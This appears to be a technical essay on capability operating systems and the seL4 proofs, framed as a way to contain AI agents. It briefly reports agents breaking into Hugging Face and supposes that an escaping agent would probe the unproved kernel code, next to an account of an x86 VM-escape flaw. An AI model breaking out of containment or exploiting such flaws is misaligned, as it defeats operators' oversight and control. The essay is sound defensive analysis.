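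Military secrecy rules give each person a clearance and each document a classification. People may not read documents above their clearance. They also may not write to documents below it, because they might copy secrets into them. The second rule is the "*-property" in Boebert's title.

Boebert imagined a machine on which capabilities are the only control over access to memory. Alice has a low clearance and Bob a high one. There are two memory segments, Low and High. Alice may read and write Low, while Bob may read and write High and may also read Low. A trusted program hands out capabilities according to these rules. The attack then takes three steps:

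1. Alice stores her capability for writing to Low inside Low itself.
2. Bob, who is allowed to read Low, reads that capability and now holds it.
3. Bob copies secrets from High into Low, where Alice can read them.

Each step uses only capabilities that the trusted program properly issued, yet the secrets get out.

Miller and colleagues accept that the attack works on the machine Boebert described, but point out that it depends on step 2, where Bob's permission to read data also let him read a capability. Nearly all real capability systems treat these as separate permissions, so the trusted program can let Bob read data from Low but not capabilities. If Alice copies the bits of her capability into Low as data, Bob receives only a useless number. Capabilities never cross between the two levels, so both secrecy rules hold.

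The reply to Boebert's attack clearly applies to KeyKOS and EROS. It also applies to the Plessey and CAP machines, which had separate permissions for reading data and reading capabilities. It applies less clearly to machines with tagged memory, because they keep capabilities and data in the same segments. Based on Levy's description of System/38, the attack looks possible with authorized pointers but not with unauthorized ones, since with those the machine would check Bob's own rights before letting him write. A tagged machine can prevent the attack by requiring a separate permission to load capabilities, as CHERI does.

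Boebert's argument does hold for systems such as Amoeba, a distributed operating system from the 1980s, in which a capability is just a long, hard-to-guess number. Any program that can send data can send such a capability, and the kernel won't detect it. Some designs of this type add controls to prevent this. The access tokens that agents use for online services work much like Amoeba's capabilities.

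Jerry Leichter objected in a 2015 mailing-list discussion that Miller and colleagues "cheat" a little by extending the capability model to answer complaints about it. That seems unfair in this case, because Plessey was selling a machine with separate permissions about a decade before Boebert wrote. Paul Karger's 1988 thesis is odder evidence, since he calls the inability to solve confinement a fundamental problem of capability systems but elsewhere credits KeyKOS with achieving confinement through factories.

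In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro trace such mistakes to a habit of analyzing only who has access to what, without considering how the programs in between behave. For example, a forwarder can stop forwarding, and a constructor can refuse to certify a program.

### EROS and the question of speed

KeyKOS became hard to license when its last owner, Key Logic, collapsed in 1991. Shapiro and others rebuilt it from the published descriptions as EROS, which ran on ordinary PC processors. Like KeyKOS, EROS regularly saved the state of the whole machine to disk, including running programs and their capabilities. Shapiro, Smith and Farber say in their conference slides that it recovered from a crash in under 30 seconds. They ranked security first among five priorities and performance last.

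Many people assumed that such a system would be slow. To test this, *EROS* (Shapiro, Smith and Farber, 1999) timed basic operations on EROS and Linux 2.2, using the same kind of 400 MHz Pentium II computer. The two systems don't offer identical operations, so the paper matched each Linux operation with the EROS operation closest in meaning.

| Operation | Linux | EROS |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest system call | 0.7 µs | 1.6 µs |
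| Switching between processes | 1.26 µs | 1.19 µs |
| Sending a small message through a pipe | 8.34 µs | 5.66 µs |
| Pipe bandwidth | 260 MB/s | 281 MB/s |
| Adding memory to a program | 31.74 µs | 20.42 µs |
| Creating a process | 1.92 ms | 0.66 ms |
| Handling a page fault | 687 µs | 3.67 µs |

EROS was faster than Linux in six of the seven tests. The simplest system call took more than twice as long on EROS, because the general procedure for using a capability accounts for most of the work in that call. EROS's very large lead in handling page faults (when a program uses memory that the kernel hasn't yet connected to its address space) probably reflects a weakness in that version of Linux more than a strength of capabilities.

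The EROS team adapted its tests from lmbench, which Larry McVoy created. In *Benchmarks*, McVoy (2022) complained that the team had copied his tests, avoided his rules for reporting results and published only some of the results. The selection may well have favored EROS, although the team did include one test that EROS lost badly.

A bigger limitation is that these tests measured only single operations. In June 1999 Shapiro wrote that EROS had "minimal applications" and still needed a TCP/IP stack, the software for using the internet. Nobody could yet compare a web server or a compiler on the two systems under realistic conditions. The results are good evidence that capabilities need not slow down a kernel's basic operations, but we can infer little from them about the speed of a complete system that runs all its services in separate processes.

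At Johns Hopkins, the EROS team later built a network stack and a secure window system. In 2003 Shapiro identified security problems in the way EROS and similar kernels passed messages, and development of EROS ended in 2005. One successor, CapROS, continued from the EROS code as an open-source project with commercial aims. The other, Coyotos, was a new design meant to fix the messaging problems and include a proof that its code was correct. Work on Coyotos had stopped by April 2009, a few months before another team announced such a proof for seL4.

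## Why did capability systems not become the norm?

Four commonly cited causes all contributed to the failure of capability systems: slow hardware, the turn to simpler processors, incompatibility with existing programs, and a lack of customers willing to pay for security. The cases suggest that people overestimate the effect of slow hardware and underestimate that of incompatibility.

### The iAPX 432 and the question of speed

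Intel's 432 did more than any other machine to make capability hardware look slow. *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues, 1985) reports that it took 10 to 20 times as long on small benchmarks as the VAX 11/780, a widely used minicomputer. Capabilities were an obvious possible cause, because the 432 checked every memory access against an object's bounds and rights.

The Carnegie Mellon team ran the same benchmarks on Intel's own simulator, which records what the processor does in each cycle. They found several problems:

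- The compiler did almost no optimization. It often recomputed the same expression and switched between protected environments when it didn't need to.
- The processor had no data cache and no registers for local data, so it had to use memory far more than its competitors did. Addresses and data also shared 16 pins. The processor spent 25 to 40 percent of its time waiting for memory.
- Every procedure call set up a new protected context, whether or not the program needed one. With ordinary calls where appropriate, the Dhrystone benchmark would have run 20 percent faster.
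- Instructions were 6 to 321 bits long and could start at any bit, which made them slow to decode. This cost about 3 percent of the time.

Only the compulsory protected call has much to do with capabilities, and a later version could have made it optional.

Colwell, Gehringer and Jensen published a fuller study in 1988, whose estimates Smotherman summarizes in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*. They estimated that the compiler reduced throughput by 25 to 35 percent and the instruction set by another 5 to 10 percent, and that neither loss came from the object-based design. They also proposed hardware improvements, such as registers and wider buses. But even with all the corrections and additions, they expected the 432's style of object orientation to slow the machine by a factor of two to three.

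That is a large penalty, and it seems to conflict with Colwell's 1995 remark that the slowness was "not intrinsic" to the design philosophy. They could both be true if the slowness came from Intel's unusually ambitious version of capabilities, in which even the physical processors were objects, rather than from capabilities themselves. The distinction would hardly have mattered to a customer in 1981, since the machine was slow either way.

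*Revisiting the Intel 432* (2008) disputes the study's conclusion that "artifacts" of the implementation, more than the concepts, explained the poor performance. It argues that the concepts caused the artifacts, because the object hardware took up chip area that could have held caches and registers. This is plausible for 1981, when even the main processor needed two chips, but the competition for space matters much less now that chips have room for both.

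A hobbyist recently used hand-written code to calculate 2,048 digits of pi on a real 432. An Intel 8086 took 2.5 times as long, according to Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026). In a discussion started by spc476, David Chisnall, who has worked on CHERI, objected that this benchmark is almost all arithmetic and does no memory management. The program also stayed in one context, so it never made a protected call. The result supports the view that the compiler helped make the 432 slow, but it is weak evidence of how much protection slowed it.

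### Processors and page tables

While Intel was moving operating-system functions into hardware, researchers at IBM, Berkeley and Stanford were simplifying the processor. Their designs, known as RISC (reduced instruction set computers), had a small set of simple instructions, most of which finished in one cycle. The compiler combined these instructions to perform more complex operations. Berkeley's RISC I had 31 instructions, while the VAX had hundreds.

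Colwell and colleagues denied that the 432 proved the RISC side right, pointing out that its built-in message passing was much faster than an equivalent software version. Still, looking up each capability in a table fits poorly with a processor design meant to finish an instruction every cycle.

Another reason was that ordinary processors already needed page tables for virtual memory, and the same tables could keep processes apart without any change to the programs. Page tables can't separate two small objects on the same page, but few buyers were asking for that. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues) describes how the success of virtual memory shifted capability research toward microkernels, which leave drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. Most commercial vendors then rejected microkernels because monolithic kernels were faster.

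Luck mattered too. *The complex history of the Intel i960 RISC processor* (2023) says the 432 fell so far behind schedule that Intel quickly designed a stopgap, the 8086. IBM chose a version of the 8086 for its personal computer, and every program written for that line made it harder to switch to another. Intel eventually put the cost of the 432 at around $25 million, though The Chip Letter's *iAPX432* mentions estimates as high as $100 million.

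The technical part of this obstacle has since eased. Later designs, including CHERI, put the bounds and rights inside the pointer, so the processor doesn't need a table lookup to find them. This works well on a RISC processor.

### What a Unix program takes for granted

A Unix program is written to open a file by its path, with the rights of the user who started the program. In a system without ambient authority, somebody has to give the program a capability to the file or to a directory that contains it.

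Paths are only the most familiar case. Watson and colleagues list eleven global namespaces in FreeBSD, a Unix-like system, including process numbers, network addresses and shared-memory identifiers. Programs depend on these in ways their authors may never notice:

- Starting a program seems to need only the program's file. But that file contains the path of a second program, the linker, which loads its libraries, and the kernel opens that path too.
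- Looking up an internet address makes a standard library read `/etc/resolv.conf`. The library does this at the first lookup, which may come long after the program has started.
- The `kill` function stops a process by its number. Any program can guess a number, so the kernel has to check user accounts to decide whether to obey.

Removing ambient authority breaks libraries as well as the programs that use them. Anyone building a new capability system had to persuade other people to rewrite their software or do without it. EROS, for instance, performed well in tests of its kernel but had hardly any applications.

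### Who would have paid?

Tymshare had a business reason to develop KeyKOS, because its customers shared machines and didn't trust one another. It started the project in 1975 under the name Gnosis, according to Agorics, a later licensee. But in 1984 a recession and changing markets led to Tymshare's sale to McDonnell Douglas, according to the Computer History Museum's *Tymshare, Inc*. Key Logic took over KeyKOS and was still revising its main description of the system, Hardy (1985), in December 1990, but the company collapsed in 1991. Agorics then licensed the system and its patents and used the ideas in its e-business products.

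The market for KeyKOS shrank as people got their own computers and bought less time on shared machines. None of this suggests that customers found it insecure or too slow. A personal computer had only one user, so it didn't need to protect users from each other. A malicious program could still misuse that user's rights, but the danger was small until ordinary people began to run code from the internet.

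Switching to capability systems would have required developers to rewrite their programs and buyers to give up familiar software. The benefit was a lower chance of a future break-in, which buyers couldn't see when comparing two products. Some of that benefit would have gone to people who had no part in the switch, such as the next person attacked from a hijacked computer.

Customers' security requirements could work against capabilities, as they did at IBM. The company removed the permanent rights from AS/400 pointers to earn C2, a US government security rating that required access control by individual user. The change applied to all customer code, but the operating system's own code kept the old kind of pointer. IBM i, the present-day version, still has tagged pointers, as *The PowerPC AS Tagged Memory Extensions* describes.

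IBM could make this change because System/38's compilers produced an intermediate language, which the system translated for the hardware, so customers' programs didn't depend on the hardware's details. This also helps explain how IBM could sell capability hardware in the first place, when most companies would have had to ask their customers to rewrite their programs.

### Capsicum: capabilities inside Unix

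Capsicum tries to avoid the rewrite by adding capabilities to an existing system. Researchers at Cambridge and Google built it for FreeBSD and described it in 2010. A program uses it as follows:

1. The program starts normally, with all the user's rights, and opens the files and connections it will need.
2. It wraps each file descriptor in a capability that permits only certain operations. There are about 60 rights to choose from. This step matters because even a read-only descriptor normally lets a program change the file's permissions.
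3. It calls `cap_enter`, which puts the process into capability mode. The process can't leave this mode, and any process it starts is in it too.
4. The kernel now refuses requests that use global names. The program can still use the capabilities it holds and open files inside a directory for which it has one. With a capability to `/lib`, it can open `libc.so.7` but not `../etc/passwd`.
5. Another process can send it more capabilities over a connection it already has.

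Any capability system has the awkward problem of where a program gets its first capabilities. Step 1 also solves this problem, because the program collects them using the ordinary Unix rights that it is about to give up.

The original version bans `..` from paths altogether. If it instead let a program go up a level as long as it stayed inside its directory, two cooperating sandboxes could escape by moving directories while the kernel was following the path.

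The work needed to adapt a program to capability mode depends heavily on how the program is built. The researchers needed only two lines of code for tcpdump, which captures and displays network traffic, though they then had to fix two problems: it could still read the user's key presses, and it could no longer look up internet names. The compression program gzip took 409 lines, or 16 percent more code, because they had to split it into two processes. The new version at first ran faster than the old one because the chosen compression level never reached the sandboxed process, a bug that the compiler could not detect.

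Google's Chromium browser needed about 100 lines of code to use Capsicum. Its Windows sandbox had 22,350 lines, and one of its Linux sandboxes had 11,301. The comparison makes Capsicum look somewhat better than it should, because Chromium's developers had already split the browser into processes designed to run with few rights.

The cost in speed was small:

| Operation | Added time |
|---|---|
| Read one byte through a capability | 0.06 µs (9%) |
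| Read 10,000 bytes through a capability | 0.07 µs (4%) |
| Enter capability mode | 1.2 µs, once |
| Create a separate sandbox, exchange one message and close it | 1.5 ms in total |
| Run gzip in a sandbox | 2.4 ms per run |

For files of about 512 KB, the two versions of gzip performed within 5 percent of each other. Watson and colleagues called "programmability" the single largest problem. Programmers have to divide a program into parts that exchange messages, find the divisions that improve security, and debug the result.

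Capsicum is still in FreeBSD. According to the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, it first shipped as an experimental feature of version 9.0, and the programs adapted to use it include tcpdump, gzip and OpenSSH. A 2025 talk at BSDCan, a conference for BSD users, compared it with OpenBSD's `pledge`, with which a program limits itself to certain kinds of system service. Developers also worked on a Linux version, but it never became part of the standard kernel.

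Capsicum suits programs whose developers adapt them to it, so an agent's harness can't put an arbitrary shell command into capability mode and expect it to work. Plash, a shell by Mark Seaborn that Watson and colleagues discuss, comes closer to what a harness needs. The shell keeps the user's rights and runs each command in a sandbox with the files it should work on. A simple filter needs almost no changes to run this way, but a compiler is harder because it may open hundreds of files not named on the command line.

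### Fuchsia: a new system that had to run Linux programs

Google could afford to start again with a new operating system, Fuchsia, and a new kernel, Zircon. Fuchsia programs use resources through capabilities called handles, and there is no global file system. At first, developers had to recompile Unix programs for Fuchsia, using a partial version of the Unix interface that lacked functions such as `kill`.

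Fuchsia's *RFC-0082* (2021) explains why recompiling software for Fuchsia stopped being enough. Google wanted to run software that it couldn't recompile, such as Android apps containing machine code for Linux. Its engineers designed Starnix, an ordinary program that imitates the Linux kernel. When a Linux program tries to write to a file, Fuchsia's kernel, Zircon, passes the system call to Starnix. Starnix finds the Fuchsia connection behind the program's file descriptor and sends a write request over it. Starnix handles `kill` by keeping its own table of process numbers and checking user accounts, much as Linux does. It also assembles a "global" file system from the directories it can reach.

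Starnix thus recreates ambient authority, but only inside a container. Linux programs in one Starnix instance can affect each other in the usual ways. Outside it, they can do only what the instance's capabilities allow. Two programs that need strong isolation can run in separate instances.

The engineers considered running Linux in a virtual machine, which would have been less work. They preferred Starnix because it fits better with the rest of Fuchsia and because, with a virtual machine, the two kernels would schedule programs independently. Their early method of intercepting system calls was too slow for real use, so Fuchsia's *RFC-0261* proposed new kernel features to speed it up.

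Imitating Linux faithfully also means rebuilding some of its complexity. The July release notes from Fuchsia (2026) include fixes for flaws in Starnix's handling of user accounts that let programs gain extra rights. Linux has had many flaws of this type. On Fuchsia, an attacker who takes over Starnix still has to get past Zircon, or misuse the capabilities that Starnix holds, to reach anything else.

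By March 2024, Google had moved all three models of its Nest Hub smart display from a Linux-based system to Fuchsia (9to5Google, *Fuchsia version 16 rolling out to Nest Hub devices, here’s what’s new*, 2024). According to 9to5Google, the change brought no new features to the second-generation model, and Google was already preparing an Android tablet to replace the line. Fuchsia remains in development, and its January 2026 release notes cover smart displays and unnamed "other products", but Google's phones still run Android on Linux.

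The Nest Hub shows that a capability system can work in a mass-market product. But it is about the easiest case, since Google controls the device and nearly all of its software, so we can't infer from it whether outside developers would write for such a system.

### Are agents different?

Speed and hardware design are much weaker objections now than they were in 1981. Dependence on existing software is still an obstacle, as is the question of who would pay to replace it.

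Agents strengthen the economic case for capability systems. Cloud companies, like Tymshare before them, run code for customers who don't trust each other, and AWS already spends heavily on keeping its customers apart. A company that runs an agent on its own data would suffer much of the damage if containment failed, so it has a reason to pay for containment. The incentive is weaker when the damage falls on someone else, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

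It's also easier to decide what an agent should be able to reach than what a program on a desktop computer should. The project folder and websites that a task requires are often known in advance, so the harness can supply those capabilities at the start. Because the harness can create a new environment for each task, nobody has to move years of files and habits to a new system.

Inside that environment, however, a coding agent uses a shell, compilers, package managers and test suites, and these programs rely on global names and inherited rights. Agents could do much of the rewriting, but a converted program can run and still be wrong, as the gzip bug showed. The customer's own project may also depend on Linux.

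A more realistic arrangement is to leave the Linux tools unmodified and use capabilities to control what the whole environment can reach, as Fuchsia does with Starnix. Programs in the same environment could still interfere with one another. An operator who wanted to keep an agent's downloaded packages away from its source code would need to put them in separate environments and decide what may pass between them.

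## What has been proved about seL4 and other kernels, and what do the proofs assume?

Capabilities can control what a whole Linux environment reaches only if the kernel beneath it enforces them correctly. The best evidence that a kernel can do this comes from seL4. In 2009 its developers, the research group Trustworthy Systems (now at the University of New South Wales), finished a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code follows its specification. They and others have since extended the proofs to compiled code and security. But the proofs leave out some code and hardware that every seL4 system depends on, and in 2026 the developers fixed serious flaws in those parts.

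### Objects, messages and memory

seL4 has no file system, network software or device drivers. Those run as ordinary programs. The kernel manages only a few types of object, and a program can use an object only through a capability. Heiser (2024), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, lists ten types, of which these matter most here:

| Object | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Thread control block | Holds the state of a running thread |
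| Address space | Determines which memory a program can use |
| Frame | A piece of memory for a program's own data |
| CNode | Stores capabilities |
| Endpoint | Carries messages between programs |
| Untyped | Free memory that can become any of the others |

Programs can write data only to frames, so they cannot directly alter the capabilities in CNodes. Boebert's attack fails on seL4 for the same reason.

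To read a file, a program needs a capability to send messages to an endpoint, and the file server needs one to receive them. The kernel delivers the request, and the server replies along a return path that the kernel sets up for the call. The program's capability doesn't reveal what is at the other end, so an operator can connect the endpoint to a monitor that holds the real file capability and performs only acceptable requests. A broker for an agent could work this way. Some endpoint capabilities also include a "grant" right, which lets the sender include capabilities in a message.

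The way seL4 handles memory is more unusual:

1. When the machine starts, the kernel sets aside a fixed amount of memory for its own data and stack. It gives the first program capabilities to all the rest, as untyped memory.
2. To create a thread, a program chooses some of its untyped memory and asks the kernel to "retype" it into a thread control block. The kernel then keeps its record of the thread in that memory. It refuses to retype memory that is still in use, since otherwise a program could hold the same memory as a frame and edit the kernel's records.
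3. A program can pass untyped memory to another program, which can create its own objects from it.
4. The kernel keeps track of which capabilities came from which. If a program revokes a capability, the kernel also deletes every capability derived from it, including copies that other programs hold. Once nothing uses the memory, it can become untyped again.

Most kernels take memory for their internal records from a shared pool. On Linux, a hostile program that keeps starting processes can use up that pool unless an administrator has set limits. seL4 has no such pool. A program must supply the memory for any records the kernel keeps for it, and if it runs out, only its own requests fail. Heiser explains that this is why the kernel itself cannot run out of memory. An operator can also clean up after an agent easily, by giving the agent's environment one region of memory and later revoking everything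 created from it.

seL4 can also act as a hypervisor. Each virtual machine has its own monitor program, which emulates devices and runs without kernel privileges. If an agent takes over Linux in its virtual machine and then the monitor as well, it still has only the monitor's capabilities.

### From specification to machine code

The main proof compares two descriptions of the kernel. One is the abstract specification, a set of logical formulas that define what each system call may do. The other is the C code, translated into the same logic. If we write beh(X) for the set of all possible behaviors of X, the theorem is

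beh(C code) ⊆ beh(specification)

The C code never does anything that the specification doesn't allow, a relation called refinement. Anything true of every behavior the specification allows is therefore also true of the code, so people can reason about the kernel from its specification alone.

Nobody can list all the behaviors of a kernel, so the proof proceeds one step at a time. It uses a relation R that links each state c of the running code to a matching state a of the specification. The developers had to show that

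if R(a, c) and the code can go from c to c′, then the specification can go from a to some a′ with R(a′, c′)

If the two start in matching states, they match after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. To prove this for each system call, the team also had to prove many invariants, which are facts that stay true while the kernel runs.

The seL4 proof took about 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C. Isabelle, the program that checks the proof, lets users write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet. The team removed the last "sorry" on July 29, 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The foundation, which oversees the kernel's development, accepts changes to verified code only with updated proofs. The proofs now exceed a million lines.

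The theorem rules out classes of flaws that attackers use against other kernels. For example, the verified C code can't write past the end of an array or follow a null pointer, because the specification doesn't allow either.

A processor doesn't run C, however. The developers compile seL4 with GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and its own bugs. A compiler could even be malicious and insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source, as Ken Thompson explained in 1984. So the team built a tool that checks the compiler's output instead of trusting the compiler. The tool uses a formal model of the processor's instructions to turn the machine code into a graph of its possible steps. It turns the C code into a graph of the same type, rewrites it in ways that preserve its meaning, and splits both into small pieces. Automatic solvers then try to prove that the matching pieces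 are equivalent. If they succeed everywhere, we have

beh(machine code) ⊆ beh(C code) ⊆ beh(specification)

This also removes the risk that the compiler and the proof interpret C differently. Trustworthy Systems notes that the tool works if the compiler optimizes the code only moderately.

### What the security theorems mean

A kernel can follow its specification and still be insecure if the specification is bad. The seL4 developers therefore proved that the specification enforces integrity, availability and confidentiality in systems that meet certain conditions.

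Integrity is the most useful of these for containment. The theorem starts from a policy P, a fixed list of which programs have which rights over which others. Suppose that program A is running and the system goes from state s to state s′. Slightly simplified, integrity means that for every object x,

s(x) ≠ s′(x) ⇒ owner(x) = A, or P contains (A, r, owner(x)) for some right r that permits this change

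So if anything changed while A was running, either it belonged to A or the policy let A change it in that way. A companion theorem, authority confinement, ensures that A can't escape the policy by collecting new capabilities:

rights(s) ⊆ P ⇒ rights(s′) ⊆ P

If the programs' actual rights are within the policy at the start, they stay within it forever.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* illustrates both theorems with two programs and one endpoint. Let A be the process that runs an agent's code and B a broker that holds a password. The policy allows A only to send messages to B. Whatever machine code the agent runs, outside A it can change only B's message buffer and B's thread state (a message wakes B if it is waiting). It can't alter B's code or the stored password, and no sequence of system calls will give it the right to. But neither theorem guarantees that B won't respond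 to a message in an unsafe way.

The policy must also meet some conditions, for example that programs that don't trust each other can't write to each other's memory. If one program can grant capabilities to another, the policy has to treat the two as a single program. Therefore, if the proof is to treat a broker and an agent as separate, the broker must return only data to the agent, not capabilities.

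Availability means that one program can't stop another from using resources it has a right to. For memory, this follows largely from the untyped scheme. The proofs don't cover whether a program gets processor time promptly, as Heiser acknowledges in his 2024 paper.

Confidentiality is the hardest to state. Imagine two runs of a system that look identical to B and differ only in a secret that A holds. If the policy allows no flow of information from A to B, then B's view must stay the same in both runs:

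s ~B t ⇒ s′ ~B t′

Here s ~B t means that B can't distinguish states s and t, and s′ and t′ are the states that follow them.

Code can correctly implement a specification that preserves confidentiality and still leak secrets. Suppose the specification allows a system call to return either 0 or 1. Code that returned one bit of another user's password would satisfy it. seL4's developers had to remove such choices from the specification before they could prove confidentiality for the C code.

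The theorem also requires a rigid division of processor time. Otherwise A could signal to B by being busy or idle, which is Lampson's covert channel. seL4 therefore puts programs into "domains" that take turns on a fixed schedule, and confidentiality holds only between domains, not between threads in the same domain. Until this year, developers had to compile one schedule permanently into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 proof effort, has since added and verified a way to load a schedule at startup and switch between schedules later, so a system can, for example, use long turns while its virtual machines start and shorter ones afterward. Agents that start and stop at unpredictable times still fit this scheme poorly.

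### Which processors have which proofs

seL4 runs on several processor architectures, and each needs its own proofs. On August 21, 2026, Proofcraft announced that it had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. This was the last of the main security proofs for that architecture.

| Processor | C code follows specification | Machine code follows C code | Integrity and confidentiality | Proofs cover virtual machines |
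|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Armv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correctness only |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel, AMD) | Yes | No | No | No |

Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists machine-code proofs only for Armv7 and RISC-V. *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* announced the proof of the last of the three security properties for RISC-V. No architecture has everything in the table. An agent that needs a Linux environment needs a virtual machine, which according to the table means choosing 64-bit Arm, where the compiler is still part of the trusted computing base. The proofs for 64-bit Arm cover virtual processors. According to a talk abstract by Ryan Barry of Proofcraft in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), this required new proof techniques because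 a virtual processor's contents can stay in the physical processor's registers when the kernel switches to another program.

The limits in the x86 row are a bigger problem, because many cloud servers use Intel or AMD processors. seL4's proofs don't cover the kernel's support for virtual machines on those processors.

Two further restrictions apply to every row:

- The proofs cover only a kernel that runs on a single processor core. seL4 has a multicore version, but nobody has verified it. Proofcraft is working on proofs for a "multikernel", in which each core runs its own copy of seL4.
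- The integrity and confidentiality proofs don't cover the mixed-criticality version, which can limit a program to, say, 2 microseconds of processor time in every 10. An operator might well want such limits for agents. Proofcraft proved in June 2026 that this version's C code is correct on RISC-V, and it is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm.

### What the proofs take for granted

Every proof about software rests on assumptions about what lies outside it. Those for seL4 fall into a few groups.

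The proofs assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes. They no longer apply if an attacker can flip bits in memory by rapidly reading neighboring cells, an attack called Rowhammer. Devices such as network cards and disk controllers can also write to memory without going through the processor's page tables. To restrict them, the system needs a separate hardware unit, a correctly configured IOMMU.

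The seL4 proofs assume that the kernel's small amount of assembly code and its startup code work correctly. They also assume that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly and saves all the right registers when it switches between programs.

People have to judge whether the formulas in the specification mean what they intended. The security theorems help, because a short statement about integrity is easier to check than a description of every system call, but someone still has to judge that statement.

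The proofs assume that Isabelle, the proof checker, has no error that would let a false proof through. This is the least worrying assumption, because a core of a few tens of thousands of lines of code checks every step, and mathematicians and engineers have used the same core for many other proofs.

The confidentiality theorem covers attempts to pass information through data the kernel stores, but it doesn't cover timing channels, because the hardware models don't describe how long instructions take. Closing timing channels is still a research problem.

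### Flaws at the edges of the proofs

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a violation of functional correctness in the verified code. Over the same period, developers found defects in the multicore version and in x86 virtualization, and small ones in every class of unproved code that the verified versions depend on. For comparison, the foundation cites a study in which other researchers tested C compilers and spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. They found no bugs in one part of CompCert, although they had found bugs in the same part of every other compiler they tested.

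A clean record is what one would expect of proved code, so the location of the defects is more informative. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), from July, describes three security flaws:

- On 32-bit Arm, a program could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to clean the cache for memory that was no longer in the program's address space. This flaw was in all earlier versions, including verified ones, because the proofs assume that cache operations are safe. In systems built with seL4's standard frameworks, programs don't get the capabilities needed for the attack, but any program with untyped memory could have created them.
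- On some Arm configurations, again including verified ones, the kernel failed to keep one register separate when it switched between threads. With careful timing, one guest operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read.
- On x86, a virtual machine working together with its monitor program could run code of its choice inside the kernel. This is a complete escape. It affected only unverified configurations.

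The escape matters most here because the design treats the monitor as untrusted, so that an agent gains little by taking it over, yet on x86 a hijacked monitor was what the attack needed. Eight months earlier, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) had fixed a crash bug in the same virtualization code, present since version 4.0.0.

After July, the developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover and fixed more security problems in version 17.0.0. The foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of them. These problems don't contradict the theorems, but an agent trying to escape would presumably search the same unproved code. There is much less code to search than in Linux, and because the developers have written down their assumptions, auditors also know where to look. Proving more code uncovers flaws too, and work on the mixed-criticality proofs revealed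 some of the other problems fixed in July.

### The helicopter and the drone

The most demanding published test of a seL4 system used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter designed for safety but not for security. In 2013, the US defense research agency DARPA hired professional attackers (a "red team") to break into the helicopter. They gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

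The helicopter had two main computers. One flew it, and the other, the mission computer, handled the camera and the link to the ground. The mission computer ran one large application on Linux. Boeing's engineers rebuilt it in stages:

1. They moved the whole application, with Linux, into a virtual machine on seL4. This added no security by itself, because everything was still in one place.
2. They split the system into separate virtual machines for ground communication and camera navigation, with a separate program for the shared network connection. They allowed only a few narrow channels between these parts.
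3. They replaced the ground-communication virtual machine with small programs that ran directly on seL4. They wrote the most important ones in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine.

The red team received all the code and documentation, and access to the helicopter's external communications. It also got administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine to simulate a successful break-in. In February 2017, the helicopter flew a route in Arizona with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks took over some subsystems but did not affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

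Giving attackers full control of a Linux virtual machine models a hostile agent well, because the agent would start in the same position. The result depended on more than the kernel, because the camera's virtual machine could still send false data to the program that managed the mission, and that program had to check it. The test's main criterion was safe flight, so it is weaker evidence about whether the attackers could have leaked secrets. It also covered only one system with a fixed structure, attacked in 2017 by people rather than current AI models.

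In 2021, DARPA took a drone protected by seL4 to DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and invited attendees to take control of it. Heiser reports that nobody compromised the seL4-based system. This is weaker evidence than the helicopter flight, because a public contest gives people limited time and little reason to use a valuable new exploit. The failed attempts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried and how hard.

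### Other verified isolation layers

seL4 is no longer the only candidate. Several groups have applied proofs to other kernels and hypervisors, and some of them dealt with multiple cores first.

| System | What the proofs or checks cover | Multiple cores | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Correct code and, on some processors, integrity and confidentiality | Not in the proofs | Military systems, mass-produced cars |
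| CertiKOS | Correct code, including code that runs concurrently | Yes | Research systems |
| SeKVM | Secrecy and integrity of virtual machines' data | Yes | Research version of Linux |
| pKVM | Proofs of some parts, systematic tests of others | Yes | Android phones |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Isolation between customers' virtual machines | Yes | AWS servers with Graviton5 processors |

In 2016, researchers at Yale University showed that a concurrency proof was feasible for a kernel with CertiKOS, which had about 6,500 lines of C and assembly code. They divided the kernel into many thin layers and proved each one using only the specification of the layer below.

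SeKVM, from Columbia University, is a modified version of KVM, the Linux hypervisor that Firecracker depends on. Its developers moved the code that controls access to virtual machines' memory into a small core and proved that this core protects the machines' data even if an attacker takes over the rest of Linux. That would remove most of Linux from the trusted computing base for protecting this data. An agent that broke out into the host's Linux system still couldn't read other virtual machines' memory, but it could use the host's network connection. SeKVM is therefore better suited to a cloud company protecting customers from each other than to an operator trying to keep an agent off the internet.

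Google's pKVM hypervisor brings a similar split to ordinary phones. The evidence for it combines proof and testing. Researchers at Cambridge proved its memory allocator correct, and they worked with Google on a precise specification that can run alongside the hypervisor and flag any difference in behavior. Such testing finds real bugs, but unlike a proof, it can't show that none remain.

AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine may soon be the most widely used of these systems. This small Rust component sits between the rest of the Nitro hypervisor and customers' virtual machines. AWS uses Isabelle, the proof checker also used for seL4, to prove that the engine keeps the machines' data separate. However, the engine isolates whole virtual machines, so it doesn't replace fine-grained control over what each machine may access.

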